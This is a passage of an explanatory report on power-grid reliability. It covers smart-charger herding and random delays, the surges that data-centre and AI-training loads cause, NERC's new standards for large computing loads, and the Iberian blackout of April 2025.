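There is fairly little published evidence for choosing ten minutes. In the 2019 consultation *Electric Vehicle Smart Charging*, the UK government reasoned that many chargers might respond to a price signal at the same moment and destabilise the grid. It took the ten minutes from smart meters, which already had a random delay of that length, and gave no megawatt figures when explaining the proposal. In its 2021 response, the government added that the delay would help during recovery from a power cut, when many chargers come back on together. It also said that ten minutes might become too short as the number of electric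 cars grows.

The random delay does not cover all smart charging. According to Akoury and Scheper, it applies when a charger follows a fixed tariff or day-ahead prices, but not when a company adjusts its fleet to prices that change during the day or follows the grid operator's balancing instructions. In those cases, 700 MW of charging can start within 30 seconds instead of ten minutes.

Akoury and Scheper also simulated how well the grid operator could track household devices in 2035. In the scenario with the most devices, demand swung by up to 37.3 GW from one hour to the next, compared with 6.6 GW in the scenario with the fewest. These figures are pessimistic because the researchers assumed that every responsive device would take part in the balancing market.

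Random delays made the largest measurement errors much smaller but also made errors last longer. The grid operator could tolerate only smaller errors when they lasted longer, such as 1,800 MW for one second but 50 MW for 30 seconds. With readings every ten seconds, errors in the high-uptake scenario exceeded the operator's limits 7,960 times a year with random delays and 4,680 times without them. Most of the extra breaches were of the 30-second limit. The delays are still useful because a large, sudden jump is more dangerous than a slow drift, but the operator also needs more frequent readings or a good estimate of what the devices are doing between readings.

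The UK government proposed extending the rule to electric heating appliances and home batteries in its *Smart Secure Electricity Systems (SSES) Programme* (2025) consultation. From the end of 2027, the draft regulations would require delays of up to ten minutes for these devices "where there is a risk of herding".

### Do prices spread the devices out?

Economists have a good objection to the idea that a million devices would all charge in the cheapest hour. If they all charged at 2 a.m., electricity would become more expensive at that hour, and it would be cheaper to charge some of them at another time.

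*The overlooked price feedback* (Hirth, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of home batteries on local grids. Nearly all found that batteries responding to prices create new peaks in demand. But 18 of the studies were simulations, and none of these let the batteries' own demand change the price.

Hirth then simulated 100 German households under both kinds of pricing. Half had solar panels, and up to half had a battery as well. With fixed prices, the batteries began to create new peaks in demand once 15 to 20% of households had one. At 50%, average demand in the busiest 1% of hours was 83% higher than without batteries. When prices responded to the batteries, it was 6% lower. The whole fleet charged or discharged in perfect sync for seven hours a year, compared with 169 under fixed prices.

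This result suggests that many earlier warnings were exaggerated, but it depends on batteries being spread evenly across the country. The price responds to national demand, so it may not reflect an overload on wires that serve a single street. In Hirth's analysis, concentrating the same kind of adoption in half as many local grids raises the charging peak in each by about 41% (a factor of √2).

The square root comes from the shape of demand at night. Suppose national demand dips in a V shape, and batteries fill the dip from the bottom up. The energy needed to fill it to height h is proportional to h², because the filled area gets wider as it gets taller. The national charging peak is therefore proportional to the square root of the batteries' total energy. With half as many local grids, the total energy halves and the national peak falls by a factor of √2, but each grid's share of that peak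 doubles, so the local peak is 2/√2 = √2 times as high.

Electric cars are harder to accommodate than home batteries because they hold more energy and charge faster. When half of the simulated households had an electric car whose charging was optimised for price, the local peak rose by 324% with fixed prices and by 24% with responsive prices.

Hirth's simulation also uses hourly steps, with a check at quarter-hours, so it cannot show what happens in the first minute after a price changes. A fleet could spread its charging well over the night, and its demand could still jump by hundreds of megawatts at the start of each hour. Random delays smooth those jumps, while responsive prices reduce the larger pile-up over the night, so a grid with many chargers probably needs both.

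The responsive prices in the simulation also depend on electricity retailers forecasting well. A household usually sees its price before deciding when to charge, and that price doesn't change afterwards, so the batteries can affect it only if retailers or traders predict the charging and include it in their bids. Many household tariffs don't follow hourly market prices.

In the one field experiment in Hirth's review, Lopez Garcia and colleagues studied 708 battery installations in low-income British households on a fixed tariff that made electricity cheapest from 2 to 5 a.m. The households' average imports from the grid peaked at 2 a.m., about 40% above their evening peak before they had batteries. The batteries' charging was synchronised, but Hirth doesn't mention any blackout or overloaded equipment when summarising the study. The increase at a local transformer would also be smaller if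 most of its customers had no battery.

### When the devices learn

A battery that learns from experience is affected by other batteries that are learning too. Suppose 100,000 of them can charge at either 2 or 3 a.m., and each hour becomes more expensive as more batteries choose it. On Monday 55,000 choose 2 a.m., which makes it the more expensive hour. If every battery then picks the hour that was cheaper the day before, all 100,000 charge at 3 a.m. on Tuesday and at 2 a.m. on Wednesday, and they keep switching back and forth.

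Slower learning avoids this. If only a tenth of the batteries in the more expensive hour switch each day, 5,500 move on Tuesday, leaving 49,500 at 2 a.m. On Wednesday 5,050 move back, and the split stays close to even.

Hirth describes this kind of switching as a risk when identical batteries respond to prices set in advance, and cites earlier research that found it. His simulation avoids the problem by assuming that retailers predict the response correctly and households carry it out. In practice, batteries differ in age and size, and their owners have different habits, so they are less likely to switch at the same time.

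In reinforcement learning, a small α (the size of each correction) makes each battery adjust gradually, a little like having only some of the batteries switch each day. But if one company trains a single model and installs it on every battery overnight, the batteries may all change their behaviour on the same day, however small α was during training. There seems to be no documented case of learning programs destabilising a real local energy market, so the evidence for this danger so far comes from theory and the behaviour of simpler optimisers.

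### One setting, one update, one supplier

Devices can also respond in the same way at once because they share a setting. On 9 August 2019, after a lightning strike, Britain lost a large offshore wind farm and part of a gas-fired power station almost simultaneously. Small generators on local networks then disconnected because the disturbance wrongly triggered their protection. The grid operator initially estimated that they accounted for about 500 MW of the lost generation, on a day when it held roughly 1,000 MW of reserve. Frequency fell to 48.8 hertz, and relays cut off over a million customers.

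The small generators failed much as the American relays did in 2003, by following shared settings that were wrong for the situation. No AI was involved, and the loss of the large plants mattered at least as much. Britain has since had to change the settings on existing equipment through a national programme. Sygensys cited this as a reason to fix the rules for car chargers before millions are in people's homes.

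A supplier can also remotely switch off equipment in people's homes, even from another country. Reuters reported in May 2025 that someone in China had disabled solar inverters in the United States and elsewhere in November 2024. It linked the incident to a dispute between two suppliers, Deye and Sol-Ark, but could not determine how many inverters had stopped or how much this had disrupted any grid. The case therefore doesn't show that the loss was large enough to threaten a grid.

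A faulty update could have the same effect by accident. For example, the maximum random delay on a British charger can be adjusted remotely, which is useful if ten minutes proves too short. But a company that mistakenly set it to zero on all its chargers would remove the protection from all of them at once.

Customers may not know how concentrated this control is. The charger manufacturer myenergi tells customers that it enrols their devices in services that one software partner, Axle Energy, manages on its behalf. A driver who chose a charger for its price or looks has therefore also joined a group of devices that one company manages. NESO, Britain's grid operator, cites a forecast of up to 10 to 12 GW of flexible consumer demand by 2030. If one platform controlled an eighth of that 12 GW, or 1,500 MW, and all of it switched at once, the change would exceed the 1,400 MW reserve.

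More households may soon respond to similar prices. According to the UK government's *Clean Flexibility Roadmap* (2026), more than 11.3 million British smart meters had moved to half-hourly settlement by mid-June. Suppliers now pay for these customers' electricity based on when the customers actually use it, so suppliers have a stronger reason to offer tariffs that change during the day.

An attacker who gained control of a supplier's platform could cause the same sudden changes on purpose, and could choose a moment when the grid had little reserve. Georgia Tech's description of DerGuard, a project to protect rooftop solar panels, batteries and controllable chargers, lists overloaded components, voltage fluctuations, damaged equipment and blackouts as possible consequences. *GT Cybersecurity Expert Helping to Chart the Future of AI* (2026) reports that Saman Zonouz, who leads DerGuard, wants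 a grid that keeps operating safely even if an AI system fails or an attacker compromises it. This seems more realistic than securing every device in every home.

### Why many small devices can be safer

All of these dangers come from devices acting together. When they fail independently, many small devices are far more dependable than one big machine.

Suppose a 200 MW power station is out of service 5% of the time. It is replaced with 40,000 batteries of 5 kW each, and each battery also fails 5% of the time, independently of the others. On average, 38,000 batteries work and supply 190 MW. The number working typically varies by only about 44, which changes the supply by about 0.2 MW, so the operator can count on very nearly 190 MW every day.

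If a shared fault also disables the whole fleet one day in 1,000, the batteries are still much more dependable than the power station, which is out for about 18 days a year. But if the grid replaces ten such power stations with ten battery fleets that all depend on one cloud service, it loses about 1,900 MW one day in 1,000, or roughly once in three years. Ten independent power stations would practically never all fail on the same day, and a loss of that size would also be extremely unlikely if each fleet used a separate service.

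Metering errors also matter more when devices share them. An analysis by the consultancy DNV for NESO found that with just 100 devices, a 2% random error in each meter shrinks to 0.2% in the total. If every meter has the same fault and reads 2% low, the total is also 2% low, however many meters there are. British regulations already prohibit systematic errors in chargers' meters, and DNV planned to recommend similar rules for other household devices.

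Small devices can also keep working without their coordinator if they have enough local control. *Coordinated Fast Frequency Response from Electric Vehicles, Data Centers* (2025) proposes a central program that divides the work of supporting the grid's frequency among cars, batteries and other equipment, while local controllers deliver the power. Its results suggest that coordination makes grids more stable, especially those with little inertia. If the central program failed, local controllers designed for this could in principle continue with their last instructions.

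Whether devices that respond to the same frequency steady it also depends on the form of their local rule. Suppose 100,000 batteries can supply a total of 500 MW, and each raises its output in proportion to the fall in frequency, reaching its maximum at a fall of 0.5 hertz. A fall of 0.1 hertz, to 49.9, then brings 100 MW, and this proportional response steadies the frequency. If the batteries instead all switch on fully at 49.9 hertz, the grid gets nothing at 49.91 and 500 MW at 49.9. That much power may push the frequency back above the threshold, and the batteries could then switch off and start the cycle again.

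The choice of default matters just as much when a cloud service fails. Suppose 100,000 plugged-in cars are waiting to charge at 2 a.m., and the service goes down at 6 p.m. If the chargers have stored their schedules, they start at 2 a.m. as planned and the grid is unaffected. If they start charging immediately, demand rises by 700 MW during the evening peak, spread over ten minutes if the random delay works. If they wait for a new instruction, the grid is safe but many drivers wake up to an uncharged car. British regulations require a charger to remain able to charge when it loses its connection, but they don't specify when it should start.

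Safer designs can cost their owners money. A charging company earns more when its whole fleet responds within seconds, and it saves money by running every device on one platform. The grid would be better off with several independent platforms and a cap on how fast any one of them could change its total demand. Akoury and Scheper considered such a cap, which would be lower for companies whose meters report less often. This would keep those companies from moving hundreds of megawatts before anyone noticed, while still allowing companies with fast, reliable meters to offer a fast response.

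## What changes when the optimiser runs on the power it manages?

Data centres raise two separate problems for the grid. The first is that AI computing as a whole is a large load that, like a fleet of car chargers, can swing or vanish within seconds. This would trouble grid operators just as much if no utility used AI. The second is that a data centre may house the servers that run a grid optimiser. The optimiser uses very little power, but its servers, cooling and telecoms all need electricity. If the grid also depends on the optimiser, the dependence is circular, because each needs the other to work.

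Forecasting demand takes far less power than training large AI models. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) gives the design power of an H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, as 700 watts. Eight would be plenty for most demand forecasts and would draw 5.6 kilowatts, less than one home car charger. A training cluster of 100,000 draws 70 megawatts before cooling.

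### Virginia, July 2024

At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a surge-protection device called a lightning arrestor failed on a 230-kilovolt line in the territory of Dominion, a Virginia utility. Data centres drawing about 1,500 MW then disconnected from the grid. NERC's *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* (2025) reconstructs how this happened.

When relays disconnect a faulty line, automatic controls usually try to reconnect it, because many faults clear by themselves. This line's controls made three attempts from each end. The arrestor had failed permanently, so the attempts kept bringing the fault back, and the area had six faults in 82 seconds. Each lasted 42 to 66 milliseconds, and the relays cleared every one correctly. Nearby voltage fell to 25–40% of normal during the faults.

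Data centres protect their computers from such dips with an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), usually a bank of batteries that takes over instantly. When the voltage recovers, a typical battery system returns the load to the grid. Some sites use a flywheel and a diesel engine instead, and staff there typically have to switch the load back by hand.

The data centres' owners also told NERC about a control that counts voltage dips. Typically, if it detects three within a minute, it moves the whole site to backup power until someone reconnects it. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 MW of demand then left the grid and stayed off for hours. If there had been only one attempt to reconnect the line, the counters would have reached only two. NERC now advises utilities to consider these counters when they set up automatic reconnection.

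Frequency rose to 60.047 hertz and took about four minutes to settle. Voltage reached 107% of normal, and operators switched off capacitors to bring it down. Neither rise was dangerous, but the event worried NERC because planners had prepared for the sudden loss of large power stations and not for losing so many customers at once.

### A larger loss in July 2026

Dominion's area lost about 1,500 MW again on 17 February 2025. At 7:56 am on 22 July 2026, a mechanical failure took a 230-kilovolt line in northern Virginia out of service. According to PJM, data centres drawing 2,970 MW switched to backup power. This drop in demand raised the voltage, which caused another 1,099 MW of demand to disconnect.

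The two waves total 4,069 MW, but PJM's total load fell by 3,779 MW, from 99,984 to 96,205. Some demand may have returned or risen in the meantime. In *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event*, Wharton (2026) calls the event the largest load transfer PJM has experienced and thinks the likely cause was poor ride-through (the ability to stay connected during a brief disturbance).

PJM reduced generation and brought its area control error back within limits in nine minutes; NERC allows 30. A smaller grid would have had more trouble. The change was more than two and a half times the 1,400 MW loss that Britain held reserves to cover in September 2025.

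The cause resembles the shared settings that tripped American lines in 2003 and small British generators in 2019. PJM compares the problem to the way wind and solar inverters used to disconnect during minor faults. It adopted voluntary guidelines for those inverters in 2019. Some cryptocurrency mines have also cut their demand during routine faults, according to a review by NERC (2026).

None of these events caused a blackout, and the published accounts don't separate AI from other computing. The events show that a concentration of data centres can disturb a grid, whether or not the servers are running AI.

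### How AI training makes demand swing

Training a large AI model can make a data centre's power demand rise and fall even in normal operation. Each chip processes its own share of the data, then all the chips exchange results before the next round. A chip draws close to its maximum power while calculating and may drop almost to idle during the exchange. Because the chips all pause at the same time, their variations don't cancel out.

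Choukse, Warrier and colleagues (2025), a team from Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, measured the power swings of a large training job in *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters*. Such swings can repeat more than once a second or only every few tens of seconds, and the team estimates they can reach tens or hundreds of megawatts. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* gives an illustrative example in which each chip's power is assumed to fall from 700 to 100 watts. Losses in the power supply raise the change on the grid's side to 667 watts per chip, so 100,000 chips would produce a swing of 66.7 MW every one to ten seconds.

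That is small compared with a large interconnection, but timing can magnify it. A grid has natural frequencies, like a playground swing, and a modest push at the right rhythm builds up a large motion. For a simple oscillator with damping ratio ζ, a rhythmic push at the natural frequency produces a response

1 / (2ζ)

times as large as a steady push of the same strength. If ζ is 0.05, the response is ten times as large, and if ζ is 0.2, it is only two and a half times as large.

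Choukse and colleagues found most of the variation between 0.2 and 3 hertz. Whole regions of a grid can oscillate against each other below about 1 hertz, and neighbouring generators can do so between 1 and 2.5 hertz. They also warn of damage to turbine shafts, but they put shaft resonance at 7 hertz and above, so most of the measured variation seems more dangerous to the grid's stability than to its turbines.

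The paper's main precedent is a January 2019 incident in Florida that involved no computers. A faulty power station produced power swings of about 200 MW, and the resulting grid oscillations stopped only when operators took the unit out of service. They caused no serious disruption. The paper states that utilities have already documented effects from synchronised computing, but it supports this with the same 2019 NERC document it cites for Florida. Better support came in July 2026, when NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) reported significant oscillations alongside the sudden losses of load.

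Choukse and colleagues tested or simulated three remedies:

- Software can fill the pauses with dummy calculations. The team's program, Firefly, slowed training by less than 5%, but it wastes energy, and a fault in the dummy job can crash the real one.
- The chips can hold their own power above a floor. In a simulation with the floor at 90% of design power, energy use rose by 10.5%. Brief peaks still reach 110%, so a 100 MW job would vary by about 20 MW and break a utility's limit of 10.
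- Storage in the server racks can charge during the pauses and discharge during the calculations. This wastes no energy, but it costs more and takes up space, and covering the start and end of a whole job would need a very large store.

The team recommends combining rack storage with smoothing on the chips. It also wants a monitoring system that slows the job down or disconnects equipment when power use starts to oscillate at a dangerous frequency. Disconnection would have to be a last resort, since it would cause another sudden loss of load.

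### What NERC has done about large computing loads

NERC's reliability standards did not cover data centres when these events happened. On 4 May 2026 NERC issued a Level 3 alert, the third in its 58-year history according to Climate Solutions Law's *Proposed “Computational Load Entity” Criteria Posted for Comments* (2026). The alert went to utilities and grid operators because most data-centre companies had no obligations to NERC. NERC said the losses and oscillations happen within seconds, leaving operators little or no time to respond.

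The alert, NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), lists seven "Essential Actions". Utilities should collect data on how each site's UPS, cooling and protection behave, and include the simultaneous loss of several data centres in their planning studies. They should review a site again when it grows or changes use, for instance from cryptocurrency mining to AI training. Before a site opens, they should test it at full load and, if possible, with voltage 10% above and below normal.

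Under the remaining actions, which cover operation, utilities should make sure that routine faults don't cause data centres to stop drawing power from the grid, install fault recorders and set up direct communication with the sites. Recipients had to report on their progress by 3 August, but the actions themselves were not mandatory and NERC could not fine anyone for ignoring them.

NERC must register the companies before it can impose binding rules on them. In April it proposed a new category, the "Computational Load Entity". At the time of the alert, this covered sites of at least 20 MW, connected at 60 kilovolts or more, with over 1 MW of computing equipment. By August NERC (2026) had replaced it with two categories, Computational Load Owner and Computational Load Operator. NERC (2026) told a working group in Texas that the thresholds had also risen to 50 MW and 100 kilovolts. The higher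 thresholds spare smaller companies some paperwork, but fifty sites of 30 MW, totalling 1,500 MW, would not have to register.

On 16 July 2026, six days before the largest event, FERC's *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026) ordered NERC to file its first standards for computational loads by the end of the year and to submit a plan for further standards by 1 March 2027. The drafts that NERC (2026) published in August cover interconnection studies and modelling data, operational data and communications, and the coordination of protection with disturbance monitoring.

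NERC's reliability standards for data centers and crypto loads passed their final industry ballot by mid-October (Patel, 2026, *NERC Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Crypto Loads Pass Final Ballot*). They still needed approval from NERC's board and federal regulators (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). In November, NERC and PJM each submitted proposals to FERC (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*).

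These first standards leave out the most important requirement. PJM reports that they will not specify how large a dip in voltage or frequency a data centre must ride through, and expects NERC to address this in 2027. Until then, operators can expect to learn more about the data centres on their grids, but a fault like the one in July 2026 could still cause thousands of megawatts of data-centre load to disconnect.

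### Where grid optimisers run

An optimiser loses power along with its grid only if its servers are in the affected area and their backup fails. Grid operators generally run the programs that send commands, such as the energy management system (EMS) and automatic generation control, on their own computers, with batteries and generators for backup. NERC's cybersecurity standards have encouraged operators to use their own computers, because the standards are largely written for equipment that its owner can list and physically secure.

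Cloud services, which run software in a technology company's data centres, are easier to find among tools with less direct control. PJM built its document chatbot in Microsoft's Copilot Studio, a cloud product. Santee Cooper's work with Google on demand forecasts may also involve cloud computing. Many home batteries and car chargers get their schedules over the internet from a company's servers. There seems to be no public inventory of which grid tools run in the cloud, so outsiders can't tell how many control rooms would lose a forecast if one provider failed.

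A cloud service can also fail while its data centres have power. On 20 October 2025 a software fault in Amazon's cloud region in northern Virginia disrupted websites and apps around the world for much of the day. A grid forecast that ran only there could have stopped too, without any fault on the grid. Customers can set up failover, which moves a program to another region, but it works only if they keep a working copy there and can still reach it. There seems to be no documented case of a cloud outage causing a power cut.

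### A blackout, hour by hour

Suppose a region blacks out at noon and its optimiser runs in a commercial data centre there. The data centre's uninterruptible power supply takes over at once, and diesel generators start within about a minute, so the optimiser keeps running.

The optimiser has little useful work to do in the first hour after a blackout, because many of its readings are missing and the grid is no longer in the state it was scheduling. Operators instead follow a restoration plan that engineers wrote in advance. They find out which equipment has survived, open circuit breakers so that customers don't all reconnect together, and start the black-start generators.

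Over the next few hours, these generators send power along a few chosen lines to larger stations, which need electricity for their pumps and fans before they can start. Operators then reconnect customers in small blocks. On an isolated section of grid with 200 MW of load, one 20 MW block raises the load by 10%. A reconnected neighbourhood also draws more power than usual, because its refrigerators and air conditioners all start together. An AI forecast of that surge could help, but a model trained only on normal days would underestimate it.

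By late afternoon, communications may become the problem. Telecom companies usually put batteries at mobile masts and network hubs, and generators at the more important ones. Suppose the batteries in this region last 4 hours, the telecom sites have no generators, the data centre has diesel for 48 hours, and restoration takes 12 hours if communications work. Twelve hours is not extreme, since power took four days to return in some places in 2003.

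At 4 p.m. the telecom links fail. The optimiser still has power, but for the remaining eight hours it can't receive readings or send instructions. It can work only until the first system it depends on fails, so buying more diesel for the data centre wouldn't help.

How much harm this does depends on how well people can work without those links. Let s be the speed of restoration without them, as a fraction of the normal speed. A third of the work is complete when the batteries run out, and the total time in hours is

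T = 4 + 8/s

If crews can drive to substations and use radios with their own power, s might be 0.5, and restoration takes 20 hours instead of 12. If s is 0.25, it takes 36 hours. If nothing can proceed without the optimiser and its links, s is 0 and the circular dependence prevents the grid from ever restarting, but with any workable manual plan it only delays the restart.

Telecoms would not all fail at once. Operators can avoid most of the delay by reconnecting the main hubs within the first four hours, but they need to know in advance which circuits supply those hubs. Longer-lasting batteries would also help. The effects on hospitals, water and transport would add to the pressure to restore other circuits first.

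The delay could be much longer on a grid that gets most of its power from small devices. Suppose an island needs 100 MW from home batteries to restart, and the batteries accept instructions only from a cloud service. Crews couldn't visit all 20,000 homes in an afternoon. A copy of the optimiser in another region would have power, but it couldn't reach the batteries either.

*Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes a good solution to a similar problem inside a data centre. A controller called Dimmer adjusts the servers' power limits so that the cluster can use nearly all its electrical capacity without tripping circuit breakers. If a server stops receiving Dimmer's regular signal, it returns to a preset safe limit. Home batteries could have a default too, but choosing it is harder because using less power is not always the safe option, as it is for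 a server. A restarting grid may need a battery to charge at one moment and discharge at the next.

### When does one loss cause another?

The July 2026 event shows how one loss of load can set off the next. Suppose each lost megawatt causes, on average, g more megawatts to leave. A first loss L causes a second loss of gL, then a third of g²L, and so on. If g is at least 0 and below 1, the total is

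L + gL + g²L + … = L / (1 − g)

A first loss of 1,000 MW grows to 1,250 MW if g is 0.2, to 2,000 MW if g is 0.5 and to 10,000 MW if g is 0.9. If g is 1 or more, the sum has no limit, and the losses continue until relays or operators stop them or no vulnerable load is left.

In July 2026 the first wave was 2,970 MW and the second was 1,099 MW, or 0.37 times as large. If g had stayed at 0.37, a third wave of about 407 MW would have followed, and later waves would have brought the total to roughly 4,700 MW. PJM reports no third wave. The most sensitive data centres had perhaps already disconnected, and operators were lowering the voltage. So g changes during an event, and its value in one event is a poor guide to the next. It could be higher on a day when voltage is already near its upper limit.

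The formula suits a large group of data centres better than a single optimiser, which can fail only once. A blackout could spread through the optimiser only if it cut the optimiser's power while the optimiser could still prevent further damage. Cascades often finish within minutes, while a working UPS and generators keep the optimiser running for hours. Such a self-reinforcing collapse is therefore unlikely unless the backup fails, and slow restoration is the more realistic danger.

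The sudden loss of data-centre load is also more likely to mislead an optimiser than to switch it off. Suppose 3,000 MW moves to backup power, including the site where the optimiser runs. The optimiser stays on, but its demand forecast is now 3,000 MW too high. If the software treats the drop as a metering error, or assumes the load will return in five minutes, it will schedule far too much generation. In 2024 most of the load returned only after people reconnected it by hand. Phoning the data centres is the quickest way to find out when the load will return, which is a good reason for the direct communication NERC's alert recommends.

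A loss of load can also help the grid. If a 1,000 MW power station fails and 600 MW of data centres switch to backup power, the shortage shrinks to 400 MW. Here g is negative, because the second loss offsets part of the first. Under-frequency relays use the same effect when they cut customers off. But if 1,800 MW of data centres switch, the grid has a surplus of 800 MW and the frequency rises.

The same 3,000 MW drop in data-centre demand might relieve a grid that is short of power on a hot afternoon but endanger one with low demand and high voltage on a mild night. It can also bring frequency back towards normal while pushing local voltage too high. A ride-through rule should therefore keep data centres connected during brief voltage dips but let them cut their demand during a long shortage.

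### Data centres that cut demand on request

On the evening of 2 July 2026, PJM warned large customers in parts of Maryland, Virginia and the Washington area that it might need them to switch to their own generators. According to ReliabilityFirst, one of NERC's regional partners, an order would have required them to be ready within 15 minutes. Preliminary data suggest that demand on PJM's grid set an all-time record that day, but PJM did not need to issue the order.

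Twenty days later, data centres in Virginia made the same switch without being asked. Operators can choose when a planned 3,000 MW reduction starts, and if it is spread evenly over 15 minutes, demand falls by 200 MW a minute. When the same amount of demand disappears almost at once and without warning, they have to deal with a sudden surplus of power.

Data centres can also reduce demand by slowing down their computing. NVIDIA's *Blowing Off Steam* describes work by the company Emerald AI, with Nvidia, National Grid and others, on sites that automatically use less power at peak times while priority jobs keep running. Its example is the surge of about 1,000 MW when British football fans put their kettles on at half-time in a Euro 2020 match. Nvidia sells the chips and has an interest in showing that data centres need not strain the grid, but the idea is sound because a training job can usually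 wait half an hour, even though someone using a chatbot expects an immediate answer.

Some of the necessary controls already exist. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* describes Dimmer, a system that limits how much power servers use. Dimmer typically received power readings within about a second, and servers applied new limits in less than another second. In one test, Dimmer cut the average power of servers running low-priority jobs by roughly 7%, which would free about 7 MW if a whole 100 MW cluster were running such jobs. The engineers designed Dimmer to protect equipment inside the data centre, so a system that served the grid might reduce power further.

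Twenty 200 MW data centres, each cutting its demand by a quarter, would free 1,000 MW, as much as a large power station produces. Nobody would lose their electricity, though some computing jobs would finish late. But if a utility relied on these cuts instead of building new capacity, the grid would depend on the software that requests them and the companies that carry them out.

During Winter Storm Elliott, PJM got just under a third of the emergency cuts it expected from customers. At that rate, the twenty data centres would deliver only about 325 MW of their 1,000 MW. They should be easier to check than thousands of smaller customers, because the operator can meter each site and test it before the summer. Any site that hosts a grid optimiser can keep it running during the cuts, since its 5.6 kW is tiny compared with a 50 MW reduction.

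## Would the failure spread beyond electricity?

An optimiser's error usually has to cut off power before it can harm other infrastructure, because equipment such as phone masts and water pumps does not use demand forecasts. After that, the damage depends mostly on how long the power stays off and what backup each service has. The best evidence comes from large blackouts, although no official inquiry has attributed one to AI.

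### Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, continental Spain and Portugal lost all grid power. The blackout affected 55 million people, according to Bialek's *Iberian blackout* (2026). In ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), 49 experts from grid operators and regulators found several interacting causes. The blackout was Europe's first from excessive voltage.

Power lines themselves can raise the voltage. A long high-voltage line produces reactive power whenever it is energised, and consumes reactive power in proportion to the square of the current it carries. For a typical 100-kilometre line at 400 kilovolts carrying P megawatts, the net production in megavars (the unit of reactive power) is roughly

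Q = 60 − 30 × (P / 400)²

This line absorbs 60 megavars of reactive power when carrying 800 MW but produces 52.5 megavars when carrying 200 MW. Surplus reactive power raises voltage, so a grid with lightly loaded lines needs other equipment to absorb it.

In Spain that equipment fell short. Renewable plants ran at a fixed ratio of reactive to active power, so a solar farm that absorbed 20 megavars while producing 100 MW would absorb only 10 at 50 MW, even if the voltage was rising. Conventional power stations had to follow a reactive-power target only 75% of the time, with no rule on how quickly they responded and no financial consequence for missing it. Spain also had shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power, but operators switched them by hand.

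Spain also allowed voltages of up to 435 kilovolts on its 400-kilovolt grid, compared with 420 in Portugal. Spain's higher limit left little margin before generators disconnected to protect themselves.

Voltage began to vary noticeably at 10:30, and the grid had large oscillations at 12:03 and 12:19. Operators damped them by connecting more lines and cutting exports to France, which left each line more lightly loaded and raised the voltage. They had also disconnected some shunt reactors, which lower voltage, because voltage dipped during the oscillations. By 12:32 only about 58% of Spain's reactor capacity was connected, and operators had no time to connect the rest by hand.

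The collapse then took about half a minute:

- At 12:32:57 the grid lost 355 MW of generation in Granada.
- At 12:33:16 it lost 727 MW in Badajoz, and a second later another 928 MW across five provinces.
- At 12:33:19 Spain and Portugal fell out of step with the rest of Europe, and two seconds later the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnected.
- By 12:33:30 the voltage was zero.

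Each generator that tripped stopped absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and tripped more generators. As frequency fell, relays cut off customers, but this usual emergency defence did not help and unloaded the lines even more. The Spanish government's inquiry, *Informe no confidencial Comite de analisis 28A*, concluded that these cuts may have added to the overvoltage. It also concluded that more inertia would only have slowed the fall in frequency while generators kept tripping on high voltage.

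Decisions from the day before also mattered. According to the government's inquiry, a power station scheduled to control voltage became unavailable on the evening of 27 April, and the grid operator did not replace it. After the oscillations, the operator called on another unit in the south, but it needed an hour and a half to start. A scheduling optimiser could make the same mistake if its voltage constraints were too weak, because the cheapest plan would leave units that control voltage switched off.

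Investigators may never know the full sequence of events. WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’* (2026) quotes the panel's admission that it could not establish why some generators tripped, because their owners had no fault recordings. Digital Substation adds that the grid had too few high-speed sensors to reconstruct the last oscillations fully. An AI warning system would have had the same gaps in its data.

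### From the first minute to the next morning

Transport failed at once in the Iberian blackout. *When the lights went out* (AlphaGalileo, 2026) reports that all trains run by Renfe, Spain's national railway, stopped and that Madrid's Barajas airport went dark. Hospitals switched to emergency generators. *Consequences of the Iberian Blackout Stretch across Europe* (Pastucha, 2025) adds that metros stopped, airlines cancelled most flights, and traffic lights went out, causing accidents.

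Telecom service worsened over the afternoon. Requests from Portugal to the address-lookup service run by Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, immediately dropped 40% below the previous week's level, then fell further over several hours. The first drop was probably due as much to home routers and computers losing power as to any fault in the networks. Data Centre Magazine's *Iberian Outage Hits Telcos* (2025) reports that telecom traffic fell by 90% in Portugal and 80% in Spain.

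Mobile disruption in Portugal peaked six to eight hours after the power failed, between about 18:30 and 20:30 Spanish time, according to an analysis by the network measurement company Ookla reported in The Portugal News (2025). INESC TEC's *The blackout that left millions unreachable across the Iberian Peninsula* reports that batteries at Portuguese masts last two to eight hours, which fits that timing. Backup made a large difference. At the peak, customers of Meo, which had widespread batteries, were a quarter as likely to lose service as Vodafone's customers and a sixth as likely as Digi's. TelecomLead's *Power supply now the decisive battleground for mobile network resilience* reports that in parts of Spain, more than half of mobile users had no signal at the worst point.

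Portugal's transmission grid was fully back at 00:22, according to Balkan Green Energy News (2025). In Spain, Red Eléctrica (2025), the national grid operator, had energised all its substations by 4:00 and restored 99.95% of demand by 7:00.

The effects on water are much less clear. The EIS Council, a group that campaigns for better preparation for long blackouts, reports that pumping stations and treatment plants stopped and left neighbourhoods without clean water. It doesn't say how many or when, and there seems to be no public hour-by-hour record.

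Which services failed therefore depended on how long the outage lasted. A half-hour rotating outage would still have stopped any trains and traffic lights on the affected circuits, but most phone masts would have kept running on batteries.

### Did AI tools fail that day?

*Structural Alignment for Reliable Industrial AI* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents the Iberian blackout as a failure of AI. According to the paper, AI systems meant for forecasting and stability support gave no early warning and became "effectively unresponsive" when operators needed them most.

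The official findings do not support this. ENTSO-E's summary and briefing attribute the blackout to voltage control, oscillations and generators disconnecting, and neither mentions an AI system. The conclusions of the Spanish government's inquiry don't mention one either, although a separate working group examined digital systems. That group found no sign of a cyberattack.

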